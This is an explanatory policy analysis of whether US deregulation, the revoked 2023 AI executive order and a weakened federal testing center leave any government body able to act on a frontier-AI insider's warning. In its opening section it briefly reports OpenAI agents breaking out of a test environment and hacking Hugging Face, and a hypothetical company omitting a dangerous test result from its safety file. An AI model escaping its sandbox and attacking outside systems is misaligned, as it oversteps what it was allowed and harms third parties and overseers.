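# Whether US deregulation and preemption leave any government body able to act on an AI insider's warning

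## What a government body needs before it can act on an insider's warning

Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of early December 2026, no US federal agency licenses these models or has the specific job of inspecting them. Federal oversight has come through executive orders, a testing center in the Commerce Department, and voluntary agreements with the companies. Several states have passed frontier AI laws, which the White House and some members of Congress have tried to override.

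An insider report is a warning that a developer's current or former employee or contractor gives a government body about danger or wrongdoing. The insider presumably wants an official to read the report, find out whether it is true and, if so, do something about the company. It is not obvious which official that would be, because oversight is spread across so many bodies.

### What insiders know that outsiders don't

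Much of what decides whether a model is safe happens inside the company before release, including the training, the tests for dangerous capabilities and the argument over whether to ship. Outsiders mostly learn what the company chooses to publish, when it chooses to publish it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) points out that OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. OpenAI also kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Koch, Turner and Scorah help AI whistleblowers and are arguing a case, but the delays matter here because only insiders could have told a government body during those weeks.

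An insider's warning does not always contain inside information. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and said publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress called for action, while one senior committee member said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. A forecast of this kind may persuade a legislature to act, but an enforcement agency can do very little with it, because it contains no document to request and no decision to review.

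People with specific knowledge must also believe that reporting it is worth the trouble. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 well-known whistleblowers in 15 industries, with cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% were insiders. Half first reported to someone inside their own organization, but by their last attempt more than 80% had gone outside it. Employers retaliated in 57–67% of the cases, and doubt that anyone would act on the report was a common deterrent. The sample includes only famous cases in which the person spoke up, and this doubt may well have been stronger among those who kept quiet.

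### An invented report, and what acting on it would take

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer writes to the government ten days before the company plans to release a new model. The engineer says the model showed a dangerous capability in an internal test, and that the company left this result out of its safety file, the test results and risk assessments it uses to decide whether to release the model.

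The letter first needs a channel that takes it to someone whose job includes reading it. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the law and AI think tank LawAI, recommends a hotline or a designated government office, partly because an established channel can handle trade secrets securely and give the whistleblower some assurance of reaching the body best equipped to respond. Several federal transport safety laws already direct an agency to set up such a process. Without one, the engineer's letter could easily sit in a general inbox for its ten days.

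The body also needs legal authority, which is a power, granted by a constitution or statute, to demand information, impose penalties, or order a company to do or stop something. With a power to demand documents, it could get the safety file and the original test results and see whether the engineer is right. It would probably use a power to fine after the release. Only a power to order a delay would keep the model off the market while someone checked, so a body might have authority over the developer and still be unable to prevent what the engineer is worried about.

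A body has a political mandate when the elected officials who direct it, fund it and appoint its leaders support using its authority against a leading developer. No statute records this support, so observers have to infer it from budgets, appointments, instructions and the cases the body has or hasn't brought. That makes it easier to dispute than legal authority and quicker to change.

Capacity means the staff, money, technical skill and access that a body needs to judge a report and follow it up. Beri and Baker list adequate staffing and funding among what a whistleblower office needs just to sort its tips. To handle the engineer's report, a body would also have to decide whether the missing result reveals a serious danger or is an artifact of one badly designed test. That takes people who have run such tests themselves, and they may also need access to the model.

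The last condition is enough independence to act against the wishes of those in power. This overlaps with mandate but is distinct from it. The less the president wants a body to act, the more independence it needs. Independence can come from fixed terms of office, funding outside the yearly budget, or a different set of voters, as with a state attorney general elected by the state's residents.

### Authority without mandate, and mandate without authority

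The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has legal authority but very little political mandate to use it. Congress created it after the financial crisis, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 sets its specific duties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Gets Nod to Fire Most CFPB Workers as Court Lifts Hold*. Congress also funded it through the Federal Reserve to shield it from yearly budget fights. In July 2025, however, Congress cut the amount it can request by about half, and that October its acting director, Russell Vought, said he expected to shut it down, according to Bloomberg Government's *Full DC Circuit Will Review Trump's Bid to Dismantle CFPB*.

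By June 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) no longer examined any nonbanks (financial firms without a bank charter), according to American Banker's *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*. Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit sends CFPB restructuring dispute back to district court* (2026) reports that the bureau's workforce had fallen from about 1,723 to about 1,174, and that its leaders planned to keep roughly 556. The staff union sued, and on June 19 the D.C. Circuit's order in *NTEU v. Vought* (2026) addressed the government's request for a limited return of the case to the lower court. A court can forbid layoffs much more easily than it can make a reluctant director open an examination.

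The opposite happened in 1952, when President Harry Truman, facing a steelworkers' strike during the Korean War, ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer had the president's full backing, but the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave the president the power to seize the mills. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that courts still use the test Justice Robert Jackson set out in the case. Under that test, the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants.

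### How firmly each kind of federal action binds

The steel case depended on the difference between an order and a statute, as does much of federal AI policy. A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes over the president's veto. It can bind private companies directly, and undoing it takes another statute or a court ruling that it is unconstitutional. Passing and repealing statutes are both slow, since a Congress that struggles to do one will usually struggle to do the other.

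Congress can also give part of the job to an agency, which then writes rules. *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, from the Congressional Research Service, explains that these rules have the force of law, but only within the power that Congress delegated. The agency generally has to publish a proposal, let the public comment and consider the comments before issuing the final rule. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) sets out the same framework for repealing a rule. A new administration that dislikes an old rule therefore usually has to go through the process again and give reasons that will survive a lawsuit.

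An executive order, which the president signs to direct the executive branch, is much quicker to issue. It can have the force of law, but Richards stresses that it must rest on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated, so it reaches a private company only as far as those powers do. A later president can generally revoke it with another signature. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives the example of an order requiring federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the policy in February 1993, George W. Bush restored it in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed it again in January 2009. The main federal safety duties for frontier developers rested on an executive order that Joe Biden signed in 2023 and Donald Trump later revoked.

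A voluntary agreement has no legal force of its own. On September 29, 2026, the White House and six AI companies signed one on internal controls, audits and board oversight (the September accord). President Trump described it as "morally binding", a phrase that appears in the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". A company can stop complying without anyone revoking the agreement, and unless a separate law makes breaking the promise an offense, the government can only complain. Koch and the two co-authors add that under a voluntary system the company decides what to share. In the engineer's case, the company would not share the result it had left out of its own safety file.

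State law raises a separate problem because federal law can preempt, or displace, it under the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation contains words that override state law, from implied preemption, where Congress's intent to override is implicit in the federal law's structure and purpose. It also describes savings clauses, which list the kinds of state law that Congress is leaving in force. For an insider who wants to report to a state official, the savings clause may be the most important part of a federal AI bill.

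### When the danger is legal

The engineer also has to consider how the company might retaliate. No single federal whistleblower law protects private-sector employees, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Congress has legislated industry by industry, so railroad workers and employees of food companies each have a statute. Tech workers have no such statute, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds. They may be able to use more general laws, such as those on workplace safety or corporate fraud, where the facts fit.

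Most of the protections that do exist attach to reports of illegal conduct. LawAI gives an example close to the engineer's. A company's own tests show that its model, once a user gets round the safeguards, can provide extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon, and the company releases the model anyway. If the release broke no law, California's general whistleblower statute would not protect an employee who reported it, because that statute covers only reports of legal violations. This matters more than most gaps in state law would, since most of the leading developers have their headquarters in California. (The state's newer frontier AI law partly fills the gap, for risks above a high threshold.)

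Congress has written broader protection before. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) includes a clause from the 2009 economic stimulus law that protected employees who reported "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but only if the danger was connected with the stimulus money. The Whistleblower Protection Act has a similar standard but covers only government employees. Bills now before Congress would extend the standard to AI workers.

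Confidentiality obligations make it riskier to warn the government. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret to the government in confidence, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An unpublished test result could plausibly count as a trade secret. So an engineer who reports a danger but can't name a broken law may have no protection against being fired or sued. Nondisclosure agreements add to the risk because the engineer can't know in advance whether a court would refuse to enforce one against a whistleblower. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million in equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and Sayidali and colleagues note that the law had offered little help.

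A government body could have legal authority over a developer even where the employee has no whistleblower protection. But the lack of a legal requirement tends to weaken both. If no law requires the safety file to be complete, the engineer has no violation to report, and an enforcement agency has none to pursue.

### The case that nobody would act

A pessimist about all this could argue as follows:

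1. The president revoked the federal safety duties that the 2023 order had created.
2. The federal testing center, the Commerce Department's AI evaluation body, cannot compel a developer to do anything.
3. Federal agencies with general powers over business lack the political backing to use them against a leading developer.
4. Federal action is displacing the state laws that give officials power over frontier developers.

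Therefore, no government body would act on the engineer's report.

Readers can check most of the claims about the 2023 order and the testing center against the legal texts. The claim about political backing is harder to settle, and the evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, described the White House's opposition to regulating AI as steadfast, but also reported that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, had founded a caucus on AI safety. A caucus has no power to demand documents, so this is at most a sign that a mandate may be forming in one chamber of Congress. The claim about state laws depends heavily on whether Congress or a court has already displaced them, because until then they remain in force and officials can use them.

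Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the list of government bodies is complete. The list omits congressional committees, which can issue subpoenas. "Act" could also mean demanding the safety file, punishing the company afterwards, or stopping the release within ten days. Some body may be able and willing to demand the file even if none can stop the release in time.

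## The 2023 safety order and what its revocation removed

The president revoked the federal safety duties in the 2023 order, as the pessimist's first premise states. The revocation supports the pessimist's conclusion less than it seems to, because part of the reporting system never took effect and the statute behind it has not been repealed.

### What developers had to report

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on October 30, 2023. It covers subjects ranging from privacy to the hiring of AI specialists, but section 4.2 matters most for frontier developers. In that section, Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or had shown an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model." The term means a large general-purpose model that is very good at seriously dangerous tasks, or that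 someone could easily modify to be. Biden's examples were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if the company had added safeguards to keep users away from the dangerous capability.

Each company had to keep the government informed about:

- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers
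- who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how it protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behavior, and the steps it had taken to meet its safety objectives.

Biden also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on red-team testing. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on self-replication. The result missing from the engineer's safety file could easily have fallen into one of these categories. But section 4.2 only required companies to report tests they had run, not to run any.

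Biden's order covered models based on the computing power used to train them. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion basic calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect a company's records and premises, and take sworn testimony, where this is necessary or appropriate to administer the act. Administering the act includes studying whether American industry can support the national defense.

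In a later rule proposal, the Commerce Department explained why a chatbot's safety tests matter to defense supplies (Federal Register, 2024). It said manufacturers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and hard to sabotage. The government also had to prepare, the department said, for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

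### The reporting rule that Commerce never finished

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that handles export controls, sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to the companies it had identified. Biden had signed the order 88 days earlier. On September 11, the bureau proposed a standing rule to replace one-off surveys.

Under the proposal, a company would notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to redo an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. The questions could go beyond the order's list, to anything about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security.

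If this rule had been in force and the engineer's letter had reached the bureau, an official could have compared it with what the company had reported. The official might even have asked the company for clarification and received an answer within the ten days before release. This assumes the company had already filed its answers on that model. Because reports would have been due quarterly, a test done a few weeks before release could easily have come too late for the last one.

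The rule would also have covered very few companies at first. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, and said that the 10^26 line was above all or virtually all models then in use. (The largest models trained since then have almost certainly crossed it.)

The comment period closed on October 11, 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not finalized in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and Biden left office three months later without a final rule. As far as is publicly known, the government had by then required data from companies in only one survey, though it had planned to collect more.

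### How the duties ended

Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it 59th among 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The reasons Trump gave there concern diversity programs, the border, and climate policies that he said had overburdened businesses with regulation, and none is specific to AI.

Three days later, Trump gave some reasons specific to AI in a replacement order published in the Federal Register (2025). He called the existing policies "barriers to American AI innovation" and said that AI systems must be free from ideological bias. The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". White House advisers were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. If they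 could not do so immediately, they were to grant every available exemption until they could. An unfinished reporting rule then had little chance of being completed, although Trump did not mention the reporting duty in either order or explain what was wrong with it.

The replacement order also called for an action plan, which the White House released on July 23, 2025. The plan's first policy heading is "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", according to the copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). In the plan, the White House told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, to review the investigations it had begun under Biden and make sure they did not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation", as quoted in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. The FTC was also to review its final orders, consent decrees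 and injunctions, and where appropriate seek to change or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025) put the number of these at more than a dozen. Maneesha Mithal, a former FTC official now in private practice, told the outlet that the review was another "signal of AI deregulation at the federal level".

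"Signal" seems the right word for the White House plan, which cannot repeal the consumer protection laws. American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* argued that the plan would have limited influence unless Congress legislated. But an FTC lawyer who received the engineer's letter in August 2025 would have needed a theory of liability, perhaps that the company had misled customers about safety, and would have known that the White House was wary of new theories. Biden had been more hands-off with independent regulators such as the FTC. His order's definition of "agency" excluded them, and on AI in critical infrastructure, for instance, he only encouraged them to act. The plan is evidence of the FTC's political mandate in mid-2025, but the commission's actions since then are better evidence of its current mandate.

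### What an insider lost, and what the order never offered

The most direct loss was a set of records that companies were legally required to file and that an official could use to check an insider's claim. Without those records, an official who receives the engineer's letter has only the engineer's word and whatever the company chooses to publish or share.

Insiders also lost a federal requirement that they could report a company for violating. If the company had left a dangerous test result out of a compulsory report, it might have broken federal law, and the engineer could have reported a suspected violation as well as a danger. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets and California's general whistleblower statute both depend on whether an insider is reporting a suspected violation or only a danger. Being able to report a violation probably mattered more to a potential whistleblower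 than the data did, though it would have depended on exactly what the bureau had asked the company.

Officials also lost a presidential policy they could cite when following up a warning. Biden had made it federal policy to test AI systems before use and to enforce existing consumer protection law against AI harms. After January 2025, the president's stated policy was AI dominance and fewer barriers, which gives a cautious official a reason not to pursue a warning.

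Some of what the engineer needs was also missing in 2024. Section 4.2 created no office to receive warnings from employees. It also gave Commerce no power to delay or block a release, so a company could have reported an alarming test result and released the model the next day without breaching its reporting duty. The bureau could not have warned the public on its own authority, because the Defense Production Act keeps information collected this way confidential unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense.

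### The case for revoking it

One argument for revocation is that the reports burdened companies, but the bureau estimated that the 2024 rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all of them, roughly the work of two or three full-time employees. Agencies may well underestimate their own paperwork, but even ten times that figure would be about 25 people across some of the richest companies in the world. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, makes a better objection, which is to the use of computing thresholds to decide which models the rule would cover. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, since a smaller model trained for a harmful purpose could be more dangerous than a large one. But Biden had told Commerce to keep the criteria up to date, so this is more a reason to improve the rule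 than to have none.

Another argument is competition with China. The Washington Times (2025) reported the revocation alongside news that a Chinese company had announced new gains in AI, and quoted Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who said that most of AI's problems "require an ability to innovate faster". Section 4.2 probably did not slow companies much, because they did not have to wait for an answer before training or releasing a model. The risk of leaks is a more serious worry. The rule would have gathered details of every leading developer's training plans and security, which the bureau called "extremely sensitive", in one government office, and developers were to send their quarterly notifications by email. The bureau asked for comments on how to collect and store the data, but it had not settled the question when Trump revoked the order.

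The legal objection to the order is that Biden stretched an emergency statute. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure goods the country needed for its defense. No court ever ruled on whether the act supports compulsory AI safety reports. Commerce's reasoning is fairly convincing for models that the military or its suppliers might use. It is weaker for a self-replication test on a model meant for consumers, though the argument about hostile users partly applies there.

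Supporters of the order can reply that the power to collect information is very broad on its face, and that Trump has not read the act narrowly himself. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that his administration has used the act to put $42 million toward a natural gas pipeline and to set aside up to $425 million for coal-fired power plants. This spending shows that presidents of both parties interpret "national defense" broadly. But it goes to companies that want the money and rests on a different part of the act, so it doesn't establish that a compulsory reporting rule for AI would survive in court.

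### Whether a president could use the statute again

Trump's revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, and both January 2025 orders include a standard clause that preserves agencies' legal authority. Commerce's power to collect the information came from a 2012 order, which the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) still treated as current in August 2026. The department could therefore probably send AI companies another survey, or a subpoena, without a new law.

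Under Justice Jackson's framework, a demand for test results would have fairly strong legal support, because Congress has authorized the president to collect information. An order to hold back a model would have much weaker support. The act lets the president make companies prioritize defense contracts, but stretching that power to keep an unsafe product off the market would invite comparison with the seizure of the steel mills.

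Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list the reporting power among the exceptions. Congress has renewed provisions of the act at least 53 times since 1950, but it let them lapse in October and November 2025. They were next due to expire on September 30, 2026. A stopgap funding bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included another extension, and Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The extension apparently runs only until December 11, when the stopgap ends. Lawmakers were still discussing the next stopgap as of November 24, according to Rosenberg's *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding* (2026). In early December, the reporting power still existed but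 may have had only days left.

The proposed DPA Modernization Act would extend the powers to 2031 and raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still very little for a frontier developer. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but as of mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

Even with the act in force, the engineer's ten days would leave little time to act. Biden's Commerce Department needed 88 days to send its first survey, despite a direct order from the president. A subpoena to a single company could go out much faster, but someone in the administration would have to want the safety file enough to ask for it.

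## The federal testing center and its limited powers

The pessimist's second premise, that the federal testing center cannot compel a developer to do anything, is true as of early December 2026 and was also true under Biden. The center could still matter to the engineer, because its staff run the kind of test the letter describes and may already have access to the model.

### A safety institute with no power to regulate

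The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023, days after Biden's order. NIST is a laboratory agency that develops measurements and standards and does not regulate companies. Congress passed no law creating AISI, which relied on NIST's existing authority to study AI and help industry write voluntary standards. AISI therefore survived when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

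AISI could test an unreleased model only if the company agreed. As of April 2024, many AI companies had not shared their most advanced models with government testers before release. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving AISI access to major new models before and after release. AISI and its British counterpart then tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published their findings on each model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development.

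Even in 2024, the power to demand information and the skill to interpret it belonged to different parts of the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies the compulsory survey, while AISI had the testers. An AISI scientist who suspected that a company was holding back a result could ask the company about it, or perhaps persuade the bureau to include the question in its next survey.

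### What changed in June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on June 3, 2025, that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), removing "safety" from its name. A few days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a different new name, citing two unnamed sources. One of them had seen a draft press release in which the body kept largely the same responsibilities.

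Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". AISI's own standards were voluntary, so it is unclear which ones he meant. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, interpreted the new name as a move away from safety and toward rapid development, but described the body's main role as "more or less the same".

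The center's work did shift somewhat. CAISI's best-known public report, from September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones and found that DeepSeek's were less capable and much easier to hijack. CAISI also kept testing American products with the companies' help. OpenAI wrote that month that the center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. In May 2026, DIGITIMES reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also give the government early access to unreleased models.

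The ChatGPT Agent case suggests that the center can get a lot done without legal authority when a company wants to hear about a problem. But the engineer's company already knows about the dangerous result and has chosen to leave it out of the safety file. A government tester reporting the same result might make it harder to ignore, but the company could still go ahead with the release.

### How the center got its current name

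The second renaming followed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, across the executive branch. It applies to official communications, websites, reports and policy documents and leaves existing laws unchanged, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* says the department is updating its wording "as directed".

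NIST last modified its general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), on September 30, and the page now has the new term as its title. By October 12, Reuters was calling the testing center by its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The names therefore changed within two weeks of the order. Replacing only the old term would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", so someone at Commerce presumably chose the rest of the name.

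The center's mission barely changed when CAISI was renamed CAISSI. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, reproduced the task list that Commerce gave CAISI in 2025. The list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens in almost the same words, but replaces "AI" with "SI" and omits a reference to one NIST laboratory. In both versions, the center is industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, and its agreements with developers are voluntary.

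Trump could not have given the center much more power by executive order, because it would need a statute to fine companies or require licenses for their models. Some bills in Congress would give the center or a successor binding powers, but none has become law as of early December 2026.

### What the center looks for

CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. NIST tells it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". If the engineer's missing test result is about biological weapons, it clearly falls within that focus. A result about a model copying itself or deceiving its operators fits less easily, although "such as" leaves some room for other risks. The mission statement mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in a task about adversaries' systems.

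Several of the center's tasks have little to do with whether an American company is being careful. It compares American systems with foreign ones, looks for back doors in the foreign ones, and tracks international competition. It also represents the United States abroad, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. That last task may make the center less eager to announce that an American model is dangerous, because foreign regulators would be among the first to cite the announcement.

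### If the engineer wrote to the center

The engineer would first have to find someone to write to. The only contact NIST lists for the center is for media inquiries. Nothing prevents an employee of a developer from writing to a scientist there, and people in this small field often know each other. But such informal contact is much less than the designated office or secure hotline that LawAI recommends, and the scientist would have no set procedure to follow.

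Confidentiality protects the company better than it protects the engineer. The Trade Secrets Act, a federal criminal law, forbids government employees to disclose a company's trade secrets unless another law authorizes it. NIST's public description of the testing agreements includes no terms on confidentiality or publication, and no promise to keep an insider's name from the employer. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets may not help the engineer much either. The center has no law to enforce, so a company's lawyers could argue that the engineer was not reporting a suspected violation.

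If the letter still arrives and a scientist at the center takes it seriously, what happens next depends mostly on whether the company has already shared the new model. If it has, the center could add the engineer's test to its own evaluation without naming a source or asking for the safety file. This is probably the best thing the center could do for an insider, and no other civilian federal office is as well placed to do it. Ten days may be enough to rerun one test, but perhaps not to work out what a surprising result means.

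If the company hasn't shared the model, the center can only ask for it, and the company can refuse. Unlike an inspector with a legal right of entry, the center depends on developers' goodwill for nearly all its access to unreleased American models. Staff who followed up a tip against one company would therefore have to consider whether it and others would share less next time.

The center's freedom to publish depends on how it got the model. DeepSeek releases its models' weights for anyone to download, so CAISI did not need the company's consent to test them or publish its findings. The center learns about an unreleased American model from its developer, under an agreement and subject to the Trade Secrets Act. It could hardly publish the details over the developer's objection, and a developer unhappy with a report could end the agreement.

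### Passing the warning to someone with power

The center has no formal process for referring a case to an enforcement agency. Under its mission statement, it is supposed to coordinate with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies, but not the FTC, and the purpose is to develop and carry out evaluations. Still, officials can usually forward a letter to colleagues elsewhere in government, and the most useful colleagues may be in the center's own department.

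In June 2026, Anthropic said it would disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after the government imposed export controls on them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The government cited national security. Anthropic had put Fable 5 on general release only days before. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which like NIST is part of the Commerce Department, administers export controls. The center's role in the decision, if any, is not public.

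The pessimist's premise about the testing center still holds, but the government used an existing power to take a frontier developer's newest models away from American customers within days. That is faster than the engineer needs the government to act, so it is a serious problem for the pessimist's argument.

The episode is good evidence that the federal government can act quickly on a danger it cares about. It is weaker evidence that the government would do the same to a company it likes, because Anthropic had poor relations with parts of the administration and the Pentagon had earlier labelled it a supply-chain risk. Export controls are also poorly suited to a model that is dangerous within the United States, since they regulate which foreigners may get a technology.

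### A small budget and a part-time head

The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, carried by ABC News, November 8, 2026). AISI's allocation in March 2024 was also $10 million. If an employee costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The Associated Press gives no headcount but calls the center "tiny" and reports departures. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

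The center's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, Stanciuc (2026) reported in July in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Nobody gave a public reason, according to Collins (2026) in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*. As of the Associated Press story, the head of NIST was also the center's acting director.

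An acting head with another full-time job can approve routine evaluations, but a scientist at the center would probably want a boss with the time and standing to tell a leading developer that the government has heard something alarming about its next model.

### Why the reports stopped

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed the claim from the Wall Street Journal, which cited several people familiar with the matter. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By November the Associated Press was stating as fact that the center no longer published its research.

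The halt may not have been complete, at least at first. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, six days after Hsiao's article. Perhaps the instruction covered only American models or took effect slowly. If it covered only American models, the center can still inform the public about the risks of Chinese models, but not about the risks of the models most Americans use.

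There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this work secret, because a detailed account of how well a model can attack power grids could help attackers if it were published before anyone had fixed the weaknesses. But this is a stronger reason to withhold the details than to withhold the conclusion about whether a model is dangerous. The White House has also withheld the rules of the process. It finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. It later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

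The end of published reports probably matters more to an insider than either change of name. An engineer can no longer compare a company's claim that a model is safe with a government report. If the center confirmed the engineer's warning, the public might never hear of it.

### Closer to the White House

On October 12, 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The source was a White House official. The three, whose names are not public, would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the center six months earlier. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or Commerce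 for comment.

The November story by the Associated Press relies on different sources. Two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said the administration had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said in a statement that Trump had set up the SI Force, his AI task force, and had asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

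The two accounts differ on the details, and neither establishes that the three officials have moved. But they agree that the center now answers at least partly to the White House, and their sources had opposite reasons to talk. If the Commerce official's dates are right, the arrangement began around April, before the reported order to stop publishing and well before the center was renamed.

Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the White House might politicize the center's decisions and that officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. The center already had little formal independence, since the president appoints both the commerce secretary and the head of NIST. Publishing its findings gave it some independence in practice, because outside experts might notice if anyone softened them. Critics worry more about a White House reporting line now that the reports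 have stopped.

Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money. The money has not appeared, and Congress controls most of it, but the argument about influence is stronger. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce prompted the move, and CAISSI already has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release. A finding sent directly to Kratsios or Cairncross could reach someone able to call the company's chief executive that afternoon, while one sent up through NIST and Commerce might take most of the engineer's ten days.

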